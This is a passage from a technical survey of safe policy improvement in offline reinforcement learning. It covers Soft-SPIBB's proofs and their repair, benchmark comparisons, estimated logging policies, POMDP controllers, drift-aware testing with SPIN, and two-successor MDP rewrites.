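Q_b(s,a) is the true value of taking action a and then following the logging policy, and d(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to s under the new policy. Writing Q_b as its estimate plus an estimation error splits the sum in two. The estimate part cannot be negative, because the policy is advantageous. The error function and the budget together limit the size of the error part to εV_max per visit. The discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), which gives the theorem.

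A single improvement step meets both conditions. It values actions under the logging policy, which is itself within the budget, so the best policy within the budget has at least the logging policy's average value. This reasoning fails from the second step on. Scholl (2021), in *Evaluation of Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, traces the problem to these later steps using the values of the previous improved policy. An action may then look good only because the policy has also changed in later states, and it may be a poor choice if the logging policy takes over.

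In the running example, an admissible loss of 0.1 requires a budget of 0.005. Under this budget, with 1,000 records of each of two actions, the policy could move only 2% of the probability from one to the other. If the logging policy uses two actions equally, dropping one of them takes about 608,000 records of each, far fewer than the 32 million that SPIBB's theorem requires for the same loss. The budget of 0.55 in the table corresponds to a loss of 11, although no policy in that grid can lose more than 0.4.

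The theorem also has a gap that affects the one-step version. The formula for e_Q comes from Hoeffding's inequality, but the algorithm gets its values by solving the estimated model, and these are not averages of independent observations. Scholl and colleagues write that they do not know how to apply the inequality to such values.

### The guarantee for several steps

Policy iteration usually takes several steps, so Nadjahi and colleagues proved a second theorem for any policy within the budget, advantageous or not. It measures the budget with e_P and requires an assumption about how uncertainty grows along a run. There must be a constant κ < 1/γ such that, for every pair (s,a),

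Σ_{s′,a′} P(s′|s,a) · π_b(a′|s′) · e_P(s′,a′) ≤ κ · e_P(s,a)

The left side is the average error at the next pair when the logging policy chooses the next action. The error in a pair's value is the error made at that pair, plus γ times the error made at the next pair, plus γ² times the error at the one after, and so on. If the average error grows by at most a factor κ per step, these contributions are at most 1, κγ, (κγ)², … times the first. The factors add up to 1/(1 − κγ) if κγ is less than 1, and otherwise their sum has no finite limit.

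The resulting loss is at most

(1 + γ) / ((1 − γ)²(1 − κγ)) · εV_max

plus a term for the error in how often the logging policy visits each state, minus the estimated gain. Even with κ = 1, the fraction is 15,600 in the running example, compared with 20 in the one-step theorem. An admissible loss of 0.1 would require a budget of about 0.000006 before counting the other error term. Nadjahi and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is weaker than SPIBB's, and *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) also describes it as looser. Neither work questions whether it applies.

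### Two end states are enough

Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes*, disproved the assumption with a model in which a single action leads from the starting state to one of n equally likely end states. If the logs contain N runs, the starting state has N records, but each end state has only N/n on average.

The error at every pair is the same constant divided by the square root of its count, so the constant cancels when comparing errors. If end state i has N_i records, the average error at the end states is

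(1/n) · Σ_i √(N/N_i)

times the error at the start. Because 1/√N_i is a convex function of N_i, this factor is smallest when the records split evenly. Each N_i is then N/n and the factor is √n. So κ must be at least √n, whatever the logs contain, and the assumption fails whenever √n > 1/γ.

With a discount factor of 0.95, κ has to be below 1/0.95, or about 1.05. If 100 runs split evenly between two end states, the error at the start is proportional to 1/√100 = 0.1 and the error at each end state to 1/√50 = 0.141, so κ would have to be at least 1.41. An uneven split raises this minimum. With 80 runs ending in one state and 20 in the other, the two errors average 0.168, and κ would have to be at least 1.68. More logs do not help, because a million runs that split evenly also give 1.41. Two end states violate the assumption for every discount factor above 0.71, and at lower discount factors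 more end states are enough to violate it.

This failure does not depend on counting the error in end states, where arguably nothing remains to be decided or estimated. If each end state is followed by one more move, the counts are the same and the assumption fails in the same way.

The records at a state are also divided among its actions. Suppose a move always leads to a state that no other route reaches, and the logging policy uses four actions equally there. Each action then has a quarter as many records as the move, and its average error is twice as large. The assumption can hold only if enough other routes lead to the same state and add records. Scholl and colleagues tested the assumption on the randomly generated problems that Nadjahi and colleagues had used. For discount factors above 0.6, which include the benchmark's 0.95, they found no logging policy and set of logs for which it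 held at every state-action pair.

The counterexample invalidates the proof for several improvement steps, and with it the claim that the full Soft-SPIBB algorithm is provably safe. It does not show that Soft-SPIBB produces bad policies, because its model has only one action and so every policy is identical to the logging policy.

### The repaired algorithm

Scholl and colleagues changed the algorithm so that the policy it returns always meets the conditions of the one-step theorem. For each state-action pair, they average the returns that the logging policy actually earned after it. Hoeffding's inequality applies to this average if the returns are independent. Their algorithm, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, still plans in the estimated model, but it uses a second budget to ensure that the new policy is advantageous according to these averages.

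The extra constraint can rule out policies that Soft-SPIBB would choose. In the four-action state, suppose the logged returns average 1, 2, 3 and 1.5. Action 4 looks best in the estimated model because the new policy behaves differently afterwards, but it leads to poor results under the logging policy. By these averages, the logging policy scores 2.1 and the exact Soft-SPIBB solution scores 2.01, so the constraint excludes that solution. The approximate solution scores 2.25 and satisfies the constraint.

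The same proof now covers any number of improvement steps because it depends only on the final policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most εV_max/(1 − γ) from every starting state. V_max must bound individual returns, as it does throughout the running example. Nadjahi and colleagues used a bound on expected returns, which can be smaller.

Two limitations remain. Returns that start at different points of the same run overlap, so they are not independent. An analyst could use only the first visit to each pair in each run, but this lowers the counts. The theorem also contains no estimated gain, so its lower bound can never exceed the logging policy's performance and cannot certify an improvement.

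Scholl and colleagues also tried an error function based on the variance of the returns, using the same type of inequality as the exact version of the held-out test. In the running example, suppose the returns after some action have a standard deviation of 0.2. With 100 records, the variance-based error is 0.47, larger than the 0.39 from Hoeffding's inequality. With 1,000 records, it is 0.064, smaller than Hoeffding's 0.12.

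A second variant, Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, charges the budget only for actions that become more likely:

Σ_a e(s,a) · max{0, π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)} ≤ ε

Dropping a rarely logged action is therefore free, as in Π_≤b-SPIBB. This variant has no guarantee, for the same reason that Π_≤b-SPIBB has none.

### Penalising values or restricting policies

Scholl and colleagues divide methods for safe policy improvement into two classes. The first class lowers the estimated value of uncertain actions and then chooses a policy without restriction, as RaMDP does by penalizing rewards. The second keeps the value estimates unchanged but limits which policies the algorithm may return, and includes SPIBB, Soft-SPIBB and the held-out test, which rejects any policy it cannot confirm. Scholl and colleagues also place the robust MDP in the second class, which is debatable because the usual way of solving one lowers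 each action's value to its worst case.

The difference between restricting the policy and penalising values matters most when the logs contain almost no data. A method that restricts the policy then returns one close to the logging policy. A method that penalises values doesn't default to the logging policy, and when every action has a large penalty, it picks the one with the highest value after the penalty.

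R-MIN is the simplest example of a penalty. It reverses R-MAX, an exploration algorithm that gives rarely tried actions the highest possible value so that the system will try them. R-MIN gives every pair with at most N∧ records the lowest possible value, R_min/(1 − γ), where R_min is the smallest reward. It repeats this in every round of the value computation, so actions that lead towards uncertain pairs also lose value. In the grid of the running example, the lowest value is 0. If the logs are so small that every route to the goal passes through an uncertain pair, all actions have a value of 0 and the algorithm cannot rank them.

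DUIPI, which Schneegass and others published in 2010, estimates how uncertain each action's value is and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation:

Q_u(s,a) = Q(s,a) − ξ · √Var(Q(s,a))

The variance combines the uncertainty in the transition probabilities, the rewards and the values of the next states. This makes the penalty more specific than RaMDP's, which depends only on the count. An action with few records gets a small penalty if all its likely outcomes are about equally good. If the values follow a normal distribution, ξ = 2.33 gives a lower bound that holds with 99% probability.

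To keep the calculation manageable, DUIPI uses a linear approximation of the value function and ignores correlations between pairs. It also needs a prior for the transition probabilities, and this prior can make actions that never occur in the logs look acceptable. Scholl and colleagues found that the original version sometimes chose such actions, and they greatly improved the results by adding a rule that avoids these actions wherever possible.

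### The two sets of benchmarks

Nadjahi and colleagues tested Soft-SPIBB on random problems like those in the SPIBB experiments, with a second, easier goal added and logs of 10 to 2,000 runs. When the logging policy was already good (η = 0.9), the naive method and RaMDP had the highest average performance but were unsafe. The approximate version of Soft-SPIBB, with a budget of 2, beat both versions of SPIBB on the mean and the 1%-CVaR. It also ran faster than Π_b-SPIBB and took about twice as long as the naive method. The exact version had a slightly higher mean but was slightly less safe, and the difference did not justify its longer running time.

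Stopping after one improvement step did not make the policies safer, and with larger logs it prevented the method from approaching the best policy. The 0.1%-CVaR of the full approximate version fell slightly below the logging policy's performance only at η = 0.9 with fewer than 20 runs. So in these experiments the full version, which has no valid proof, was as safe as the one-step version, whose guarantee is better supported. But a budget of 2 corresponds to a loss of 40V_max in the one-step theorem, so neither version had a useful guarantee at this setting.

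They also combined Soft-SPIBB with a neural network on the simulated helicopter from the previous section. The logging policy averaged 2.30, with a 10%-CVaR of 1.59. With 3,000 logged steps, Soft-SPIBB averaged 3.23 with a 10%-CVaR of 2.38, and SPIBB averaged 3.19 with a 10%-CVaR of 2.37. With 1,000 steps, SPIBB was ahead by 0.02 on the mean and 0.03 on the 10%-CVaR. Soft-SPIBB's clearer advantage was that its results depended less on the choice of setting.

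Scholl and colleagues compared nine methods on the same kind of random problem and on the boat problem, known as Wet Chicken. The river is a five-by-five grid. The current is stronger near one bank and the turbulence near the other. The logging policy steers for the middle of the river and paddles back once it is there. A search chose the settings separately for each benchmark:

| Method | Setting | Random problems | Boat |
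|---|---|---|---|
| R-MIN | threshold N∧ | 3 | 3 |
| DUIPI | multiple ξ | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Approx-Soft-SPIBB | budget ε, with δ = 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | budget ε, with δ = 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | budget ε, with δ = 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The guarantees are lost at these settings, because a failure probability of 1 allows the bound to fail every time and a ξ of 0.1 corresponds to a confidence of only 54%.

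On the random problems, RaMDP and DUIPI had the best mean performance once the logs contained 20 runs. On the 1%-CVaR, DUIPI did very badly with fewer than 100 runs and better than every other method with more. RaMDP and R-MIN did badly on small logs. Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB performed best in the SPIBB family on both measures and both benchmarks. The extra constraint made Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB perform only slightly worse than its unrepaired predecessor.

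On the boat problem, RaMDP had the best mean, and DUIPI ranked at the bottom with the naive method. Scholl and colleagues attribute DUIPI's result to the difficulty of estimating the variance, since the randomness differs across the river. Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB had the best 1%-CVaR.

RaMDP's results are hard to compare across the two papers. Nadjahi and colleagues found that it stopped heading for the goal when its penalty κ was 0.0035 or more, but RaMDP performed best at κ = 0.05 in the 2022 comparison, on nominally the same benchmark. The implementations probably differ in some way that affects the scale of the penalty.

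### How much data the bounds need

Scholl and colleagues then reran the boat problem with settings that give a meaningful bound. They left out SPIBB because its threshold was very high. The logging policy, which now acted at random 20% of the time, scored 29.5, compared with 20.7 for a fully random policy and 43.1 for the best policy.

Returns in this problem lie between 0 and 80. Subtracting 40 from every return doesn't change which policy is better, so V_max can be 40. With a budget of 0.01, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB had an admissible loss of 0.01 × 40/0.05 = 8, so its guaranteed performance was 21.5, barely above choosing at random. DUIPI calculates its own lower bound from the logs. The table gives the 1%-CVaR over 10,000 sets of logs, with DUIPI's bound in the last column.

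| Logged steps | Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, Hoeffding | Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, variance-based | DUIPI | DUIPI's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

With up to 10,000 steps, none of the methods improved on the logging policy by more than 0.2. After a million steps, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB achieved about a fifth of the possible improvement with Hoeffding's inequality and somewhat over two fifths with the variance-based error. Although the system has only 125 state-action pairs, the logging policy took each action other than its preferred one only 4% of the time, so a million steps gave such an action about 1,600 records in an average state.

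A tighter bound slows learning further. Halving the budget to 0.005 raises the guaranteed performance to 25.5 but lowers the results at a million steps to 30.9 and 33.2. Reducing the failure probability δ to 0.001 lowers them much less, to 31.9 and 34.9, because δ appears only inside a logarithm.

The bounds held in every run, although the settings allowed them to fail 1% of the time, which suggests that they are looser than necessary. From 500,000 steps onward, DUIPI's lower bound was well above the logging policy's 29.5, so it indicated a real improvement, which the theorem for Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB cannot do. However, DUIPI's bound is not proven, because it relies on the linear approximation, ignores correlations and assumes a normal distribution. The same variance estimates had also worked badly for DUIPI on this river when the logs were small.

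## Unknown logging policy, hidden state and changing environments (2020 to 2023)

The guarantees so far assume that the analyst knows how likely the logging policy was to take each action, that the logs record the full state, and that the system stays the same between logging and deployment. Many real logs violate these assumptions. Researchers have dropped each assumption in turn, but had to make another in its place.

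### Estimating the logging policy from its logs

A hospital's records show which treatments the doctors gave, but not the probabilities behind their choices. SPIBB needs those probabilities because it copies them at rarely logged state-action pairs. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, replace them with the logged frequencies:

π̂_b(a|s) = N(s,a) / N(s)

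N(s) is the number of times state s occurs in the logs. In states that never occur, the estimate gives every action equal probability. SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB then run as before, with π̂_b in place of the logging policy.

Suppose the algorithm has an admissible loss of ζ and a failure probability of δ when it knows the logging policy. With the estimate, the theorem of Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes gives a loss, still relative to the true logging policy, of

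ζ + (2R_max/(1 − γ)) · √( (3|S||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2n) )

and a failure probability of δ + 2δ′. The number of logged runs is n, and δ′ is a second failure probability that covers the error in the estimate.

In the running example, setting δ = 0.05 and δ′ = 0.025 could give a total failure probability of 0.1. With 10,000 runs, the largest logs in the grid experiments, the extra loss would be about 5, although no policy in the grid can lose more than 0.4. Reducing the extra loss to 0.05 takes about 100 million runs. Even then, it leaves only half of the admissible loss for SPIBB, whose threshold rises from 32 million to about 131 million records per pair.

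Changing SPIBB's threshold cannot reduce the extra term. Some such term is needed, because otherwise an analyst could claim that the best policy had produced an empty set of logs and receive a guarantee of matching that policy. The term depends on the number of runs, not steps, because the later states of a run depend on the earlier ones. It grows with the square root of the number of actions, whereas SPIBB's own bound grows only with its logarithm.

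The proof splits the possible shortfall into two parts, one of which is the gap between the new policy and the estimated logging policy. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes argue that the original guarantee covers this gap, because the estimated policy could have produced the logs and makes them more likely than the true policy does. But that guarantee assumes a logging policy fixed before the logs exist, and the estimated policy is computed from the logs. Being able to produce the logs can't be enough on its own, since any policy that gives every action some probability could have produced them.

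The other part is the gap between the estimated and the true logging policy. The proof bounds it by comparing how often each policy visits each state-action pair with how often the pair occurs in the logs. For the true policy, a concentration inequality bounds the difference. The estimated policy is computed from the same logs, so the researchers assume that its difference is no larger than it would be with an independent set of logs. This assumption is plausible because the estimate reproduces the logged action frequencies exactly, but they do not prove it. The argument for the theorem is persuasive, but two of its steps still need a proof.

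### Experiments with an estimated logging policy

The first experiment used randomly generated problems with 50 states and 4 actions, a logging policy of quality 0.9, and 250,000 repetitions per setting. With few runs in the log, the estimated logging policy performed slightly worse than the true one on average and much worse at the 1% quantile, the level that only 1% of repetitions fall below. On very small logs, the 1% quantile of SPIBB with the estimated policy was close to that of the estimated policy itself. From about 100 runs, it was close to that of SPIBB with the true policy.

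Average performance was slightly higher with the estimated policy than with the true one, for both SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes attribute this to noise in the estimate. The estimated policy takes the best action too often in some states and too rarely in others, and the algorithm can plan a route through the first group and avoid the second. The estimate may also help because it gives zero probability to any action that never occurs in a visited state, and rare actions are usually bad in these benchmarks.

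The helicopter simulation has continuous states, so the researchers replaced the frequencies with either a neural network that predicts the logged action or a ratio of pseudo-counts. The true logging policy averaged 2.27. The neural estimate averaged 1.47 with 3,000 logged steps and 1.88 with 10,000, while the pseudo-count estimate averaged 1.22 and 1.26 with the same amounts of data. The table shows results for the policies computed from these estimates, over 1,000 sets of logs. "Better" is the share of policies that beat the true logging policy's average.

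| Method | Logging policy | Average, 3,000 steps | Better | Average, 10,000 steps | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB | known | 2.85 | 92.8% | 3.34 | 99.2% |
| SPIBB | neural estimate | 2.29 | 58.2% | 2.97 | 97.3% |
| SPIBB | pseudo-counts | 2.23 | 51.4% | 2.75 | 93.0% |
| Soft-SPIBB | known | 2.99 | 99.0% | 3.54 | 100% |
| Soft-SPIBB | neural estimate | 2.48 | 76.0% | 3.30 | 99.6% |
| Soft-SPIBB | pseudo-counts | 2.66 | 78.5% | 3.45 | 98.0% |
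| RaMDP | not needed | 0.37 | 0.6% | 3.16 | 87.6% |

With 10,000 steps, not knowing the logging policy makes little difference to Soft-SPIBB. With 3,000 steps, Soft-SPIBB nearly always improves on the logging policy when given that policy, but fails to do so in a fifth to a half of cases when using an estimate. These failures are mild compared with RaMDP's. At 3,000 steps, the 1% quantile was 1.71 for Soft-SPIBB with the neural estimate and −0.99 for RaMDP. Soft-SPIBB also tolerates a bad estimate surprisingly well. The policy estimated from pseudo-counts performed a full point worse than the true logging policy, but using it at 10,000 steps lowered Soft-SPIBB's performance by less than 0.1.

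*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) reports that SPIBB can perform significantly worse without access to the logging policy, and proposes a method that does not need it for training. The method still needs the logging policy for evaluation, either through a silent trial or estimates from logs. Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume a known logging policy and mention estimating it as a way to remove that assumption.

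### Logs from several policies

A hospital's records usually come from several doctors with different habits. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes did not test this case, and they left repeated rounds of deployment and logging to future work.

If the logs record the full state, the frequencies describe a kind of average doctor. This doctor performs about as well as the real doctors do on average, and exactly as well if the analyst weights each record by its discount. A new policy could therefore satisfy the guarantee and still be worse than the best doctor. SPIBB's proof also no longer fully applies, because the steps that follow a record then depend on which doctor was treating the patient.

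In the closest experiment, Laroche and colleagues kept their usual policy as the fallback in the five-by-five grid but generated the logs with a uniformly random policy. These logs cover every action, and the naive method was safe with 100 or more runs. Both versions of SPIBB still did much better than the other methods, but they were not completely safe when the threshold was 10 or less and the logs had 20 runs or fewer.

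The problem is worse if doctors act on something the logs omit, such as how ill a patient looks. If they reserve a strong drug for patients who look very ill, the logs show poor results for that drug even if it is the better one, and collecting more of the same data does not correct the error.

### Policies with memory

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP whose state the agent cannot see. After each action, the agent receives only an observation, such as a noisy sensor reading, whose probability depends on the hidden state. The best action can depend on all past actions and observations, so an optimal policy may need unlimited memory. No algorithm can compute the best policy for every POMDP.

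In *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers*, Simão, Suilen and Jansen restrict the problem to policies with finite memory. A finite-state controller has a fixed set of memory nodes and starts in one of them. One rule gives the action probabilities for each combination of node and observation, and another gives the next node after each observation and action. For example, a controller that remembers the previous observation has one node for each possible observation and one for the start, when there is no previous observation.

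The logging policy has to be such a controller, and the analyst has to know it. The method then has four steps:

1. Replay the controller's memory along each logged run, so that each record has a memory node as well as an observation.
2. Treat each pair of node and observation as a state, and estimate transition probabilities and rewards from the counts as usual.
3. Run SPIBB on this estimated model.
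4. Return a controller with the same nodes and the same memory rule, and the new action probabilities.

The logging controller may act only on the recorded history. This rules out the doctors who respond to how ill a patient looks.

### The assumption behind the guarantee

For step 2 to be valid, the pair of node and observation has to carry all the information in the history that matters for the future. Simão, Suilen and Jansen express this as an assumption about the environment. Every history longer than some length k must be equivalent to one of length k or less, in the sense that each action leads to the same expected reward and the same distribution over what follows. The controller must also remember at least this much. The POMDP then behaves exactly like a finite MDP, and the SPIBB theorem applies with one change, in its logarithm, which becomes

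ln(2|𝒩||Z||A|2^|Z|/δ)

Here |𝒩| is the number of memory nodes and |Z| the number of observations. SPIBB's bound contains 2 to the power of the number of states, which would now be |𝒩||Z|. But given the current node, observation and action, the next node depends only on the new observation, so only |Z| successors are possible.

Suppose the agent in the running example could see only which walls it was touching. It would have nine possible observations: four corners, four edges and the open interior. A controller that also remembers the previous observation has 10 nodes and 90 pairs. The logarithm is then 15.1, and an admissible loss of 0.1 requires about 19 million records per pair and action. If the logarithm contained 2^90 instead of 2^9, the requirement would be 91 million. The fully visible grid needed 32 million because its exponent was 25.

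But this grid doesn't meet the assumption. The nine interior squares look the same, and an agent that has seen "interior" twice in a row could be in any of them, with probabilities that depend on how it got there. No version of the theorem covers this case. The researchers also state the theorem for unlimited histories, but then the logarithm contains an infinite number of histories, so the bound is infinite. The open questions in SPIBB's proof also apply to this guarantee.

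### When the memory is too small

Insufficient memory causes an error that more data cannot remove. For example, suppose a machine is either fresh or worn, and its indicator light shows green in both cases. A fresh machine has a 1% chance of a minor fault each week, and a worn one has a 20% chance. Each week, a fresh machine has a 20% chance of becoming worn unless an engineer services it. A serviced machine is always fresh the following week. The logging policy orders a service in a random half of weeks. Under this policy, the machine is worn one week in six, and faults occur in about 4% of weeks.

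A controller without memory has only one state, "green". In the estimated model, servicing costs money and changes nothing, because the next state is always "green" and the fault rate there is always 4%. The best policy in that model never services the machine. Under that policy, the real machine wears out and the fault rate rises to 20%.

SPIBB's threshold gives no protection here, because both actions have plenty of records. The 4% estimate is accurate for the mixture of fresh and worn machines that the logging policy produces, but the new policy changes that mixture. The fault rate in the logs is 1% if the machine was serviced the week before and about 7% otherwise. If the controller also remembers whether the machine was serviced last week, the estimated model can separate these two rates and therefore includes a benefit from servicing.

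Simão, Suilen and Jansen tested the method on three small problems, with logs of 1 to 10,000 runs and 500 sets of logs at each size. In the first, an agent in a maze senses only the walls around it, and remembering two observations almost satisfies the assumption. In the second, an agent can listen for a tiger behind one of two doors before opening one. The reward is -1 for each listen, 10 for opening the treasure door and -100 for opening the tiger's door. In the third, a voicemail system has to find out whether a user wants to keep a message.

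The tiger and voicemail problems violate the assumption for every finite memory, because each further noisy observation changes the odds. If the agent hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time, opening the other door after one listen has an expected reward of −6.5. After two matching listens the expected reward is +6.7, and a third matching listen raises it further. An agent that remembers only the latest sound cannot tell whether it has heard one listen or several matching ones.

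In the maze, SPIBB with a threshold of 5 did worse than the logging policy only in its 1%-CVaR. On the other two problems, with a logging policy that used a memory of two observations, SPIBB was slightly unreliable at low thresholds. Either a higher threshold or a longer memory largely fixed this. The naive method was much worse, and on small logs even its average performance was below the logging policy's.

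When the logging policy had no memory beyond the current observation, however, SPIBB could perform much worse than the logging policy on the voicemail problem, even with the threshold raised from 5 to 50. This happened when data was plentiful, which lets SPIBB depart from the logging policy, and it settled on a deterministic policy that was worse than the random one it replaced. Randomness can make up for missing memory. For example, an agent that must go left in one corridor and right in another that looks identical will get stuck in one of them if it always makes the same choice, but will eventually get through both if it chooses at random. With one more observation of memory, SPIBB reliably improved on the logging policy.

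None of the three problems meets the assumption exactly, so these results are evidence of how the method behaves where its theorem does not apply. They suggest, as a practical rule, giving the new controller more memory than the old one. But an analyst with a single set of logs cannot easily check how much memory is enough, and each extra observation the controller remembers multiplies the number of pairs that need records.

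Simão, Suilen and Jansen propose weakening the assumption by replacing exact equivalence between histories with a measure of distance. *Offline RL with Observation Histories* (2023) uses such distances, known as bisimulation metrics, to learn compact summaries of histories, and proves when offline learning from them is efficient. It aims to reduce the data needed, not to give a guarantee relative to a logging policy. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) shows that finite memory, in the form of a finite-state controller, is enough without any such assumption when the requirement is a threshold on safety, such as a minimum probability of reaching a safe region and staying there.

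The held-out test of Thomas and colleagues does not need the full state, so it remains valid even when the memory is too small. It would reject the policy that stops servicing the machine if the runs are long enough for the wear to appear, but longer runs also make its importance weights noisier.

### Forecasting performance when the system drifts

Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, let the system change from one run to the next. Their algorithm, SPIN, aims for a guarantee about the future. If k runs are in the logs and the analyst cares about the run h steps ahead, the requirement is

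Pr( ρ(π_new, k + h) ≥ ρ(π_b, k + h) ) ≥ 1 − δ

where ρ(π, i) is the performance of policy π in run i, and π_b is the existing policy. The admissible loss is zero.

If the system can change arbitrarily, past data reveal nothing about this future run. A natural restriction is to limit how much the model may change between consecutive runs. If transition probabilities change by at most ε_P in L1 distance and expected rewards by at most ε_R, Chandak and colleagues prove that the performance of any policy changes per run by at most

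γR_max ε_P/(1 − γ)² + ε_R/(1 − γ)

In the running example, the first fraction is 380 times ε_P. A shift of 0.001 in the transition probabilities would allow performance to change by 0.38 in a single run, nearly all of the logging policy's 0.4. Chandak and colleagues conclude that such limits are useless unless the system is almost stationary. They call the bound tight and give an example that attains it. But that example's discount factor is 0, which removes the first fraction, so it shows only that the reward part is tight.

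They therefore assume that every policy's performance follows a smooth trend over time, plus independent noise, and that a weighted sum of a few known functions can describe the trend. They use sine and cosine waves for these functions. Their published formulas give constants when applied to whole run numbers, so a user has to rescale time first, for example to fractions of a year. Assuming a stationary system corresponds to fitting a horizontal line.

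SPIN tests a candidate policy as follows:

1. For each logged run, use importance sampling to estimate how the candidate would have performed in that run. The weights use whichever policy produced the run, so the logs may come from several known policies.
2. Fit the trend to these estimates by least squares and extend it to the future run.
3. Compute a lower bound on the candidate's forecast and, in the same way, an upper bound on the existing policy's forecast, each with failure probability δ/2.
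4. Deploy the candidate only if its lower bound is above the other's upper bound.

For example, suppose a new treatment's estimated performance has fallen steadily from 0.6 to 0.4 over the logs, while the existing one has stayed at 0.45. The new treatment's average is 0.5, so a test that assumes a stationary system would accept it with enough data. But the forecast for the next run is about 0.4, so SPIN would keep the existing treatment.

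The bounds in step 3 come from the wild bootstrap, a resampling technique from econometrics. It randomly flips the sign of each error in the fitted trend, adds the errors back to the trend and fits again. After several hundred repetitions, the spread of the new forecasts indicates how uncertain the original one is. The method preserves the size of each run's error, which matters because importance weights make some runs far noisier than others.

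The test bounds the two forecasts separately, so noise that affects both policies alike counts twice. The robust method in the planning section had a similar flaw. Under the trend assumption, the difference in performance between the two policies also follows a trend, so a test could forecast that difference directly.

SPIN's guarantee is asymptotic, so it does not cover a finite set of logs. Chandak and colleagues prove that the bootstrap interval contains the true future performance with the intended probability as the number of runs goes to infinity, provided that the trend assumption holds and every logged action had at least some minimum probability. Like Daedalus2, SPIN also reuses old test data in later rounds, so its tests are not independent.

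### Experiments with drift

One test used a simulated shop where customers' interest in products varies with the seasons. The other used a simulator of type 1 diabetes, approved for research by the US Food and Drug Administration, in which the patient's response to insulin oscillates over time. In both, the existing policy was close to the best one for the starting conditions, and the permitted failure rate was 5%. The researchers averaged the results over 1,000 settings of each algorithm instead of reporting the best. The table gives the shop's results at four speeds of drift, showing the rate of unsafe policies with the average improvement in brackets.

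| Method | No drift | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.0% (0.62) | 4.7% (0.28) | 6.4% (0.21) | 6.6% (0.18) |
| Same forecasts, no safety test | 9.4% (0.73) | 37.6% (0.22) | 40.2% (0.16) | 38.6% (0.19) |
| Safety test that assumes no drift | 0.0% (0.85) | 19.8% (0.12) | 15.3% (0.07) | 11.9% (0.07) |

SPIN's failure rate slightly exceeded its 5% limit at the higher drift speeds, which can happen because its guarantee is asymptotic. The stationary test failed most often when the drift was slowest, because its confidence stayed high even when the new policy was worse. Faster drift made the logged results vary more, which lowered the test's confidence, so it kept the existing policy. On the diabetes simulator, the two methods produced similar improvements, but only SPIN kept its failure rate near the limit, even though performance there need not follow the trend SPIN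 assumes.

SPIN does not cover sudden changes, such as damage to a robot or the replacement of its sensors. The drift must also be independent of the agent's own actions. Seasonal demand meets this condition, but bacterial resistance, one of Thomas's examples of a changing system, may not. Prescribing a drug more often under a new policy could speed up resistance to it, and the old trend would then be a poor forecast. Chandak and colleagues also warn that estimating the logging policy's probabilities, instead of recording them, can bias the weights and lead to more unsafe policies. A hospital that has to estimate these probabilities therefore cannot expect the same failure rate from SPIN.

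## Smaller sample thresholds from models with two successors (2023)

SPIBB's threshold in the running example is high, about 32 million records per state-action pair, mainly because Weissman's inequality contributes a factor of 2^|S|. The exponent |S| assumes the worst case, in which a single action can lead to every state.

Wienhöft and colleagues show how to rewrite any MDP so that each action has at most two possible next states, and they use the rewritten model to prove smaller sample thresholds for SPIBB. SPIBB itself does not change, and the analyst does not have to build the rewritten model.

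### Splitting one move into several

An agent that tries to move up from the bottom left corner of the grid succeeds with probability 0.75 and slips right with probability 0.10. If moving into a wall leaves the agent where it is, it stays in the corner with probability 0.15, because slipping left (0.10) and slipping down (0.05) both end at a wall. The move therefore has three possible next states.

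The transformation adds an auxiliary state x outside the grid. Moving up now leads to the square above with probability 0.75 and to x with probability 0.25. In x the agent has only one action, τ, which leads back to the corner with probability 0.6 and to the square on the right with probability 0.4. The agent therefore still stays in the corner with probability 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 and slips right with probability 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10.

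An action with k next states needs k − 2 auxiliary states, x₂ to x_{k−1}, arranged in a chain. If the next states s₁, …, s_k have probabilities p₁, …, p_k, the action leads to s₁ with probability p₁ and otherwise to x₂. From x_i, the agent reaches s_i with probability

p_i / (1 − (p₁ + … + p_{i−1}))

and otherwise continues to x_{i+1}. The last auxiliary state leads to s_{k−1} or s_k. The denominator is the probability of getting as far as x_i, so multiplying the probabilities along the chain gives back p_i. In an example from Wienhöft and colleagues, an action has four next states with probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. It becomes a step with a 50% chance of reaching the first state, then one with a 40% chance of reaching the second, then one with a 67% chance of reaching the third.

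The number of auxiliary states doesn't depend on the order of the next states or on whether they are arranged in a chain or a balanced tree. Mayr and Munday used such trees to study a different question about MDPs, and Junges and others applied a related transformation to POMDPs in 2018.

### Why the analyst never builds the new model

A policy for the original model also works in the rewritten one, since it has no choice to make in the auxiliary states. To keep its performance the same, Wienhöft and colleagues give no reward in auxiliary states and apply no discount there. In the corner, the value of moving up is then

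R + 0.95 · [ 0.75 · V(above) + 0.25 · V(x) ], where V(x) = 0.6 · V(corner) + 0.4 · V(right)

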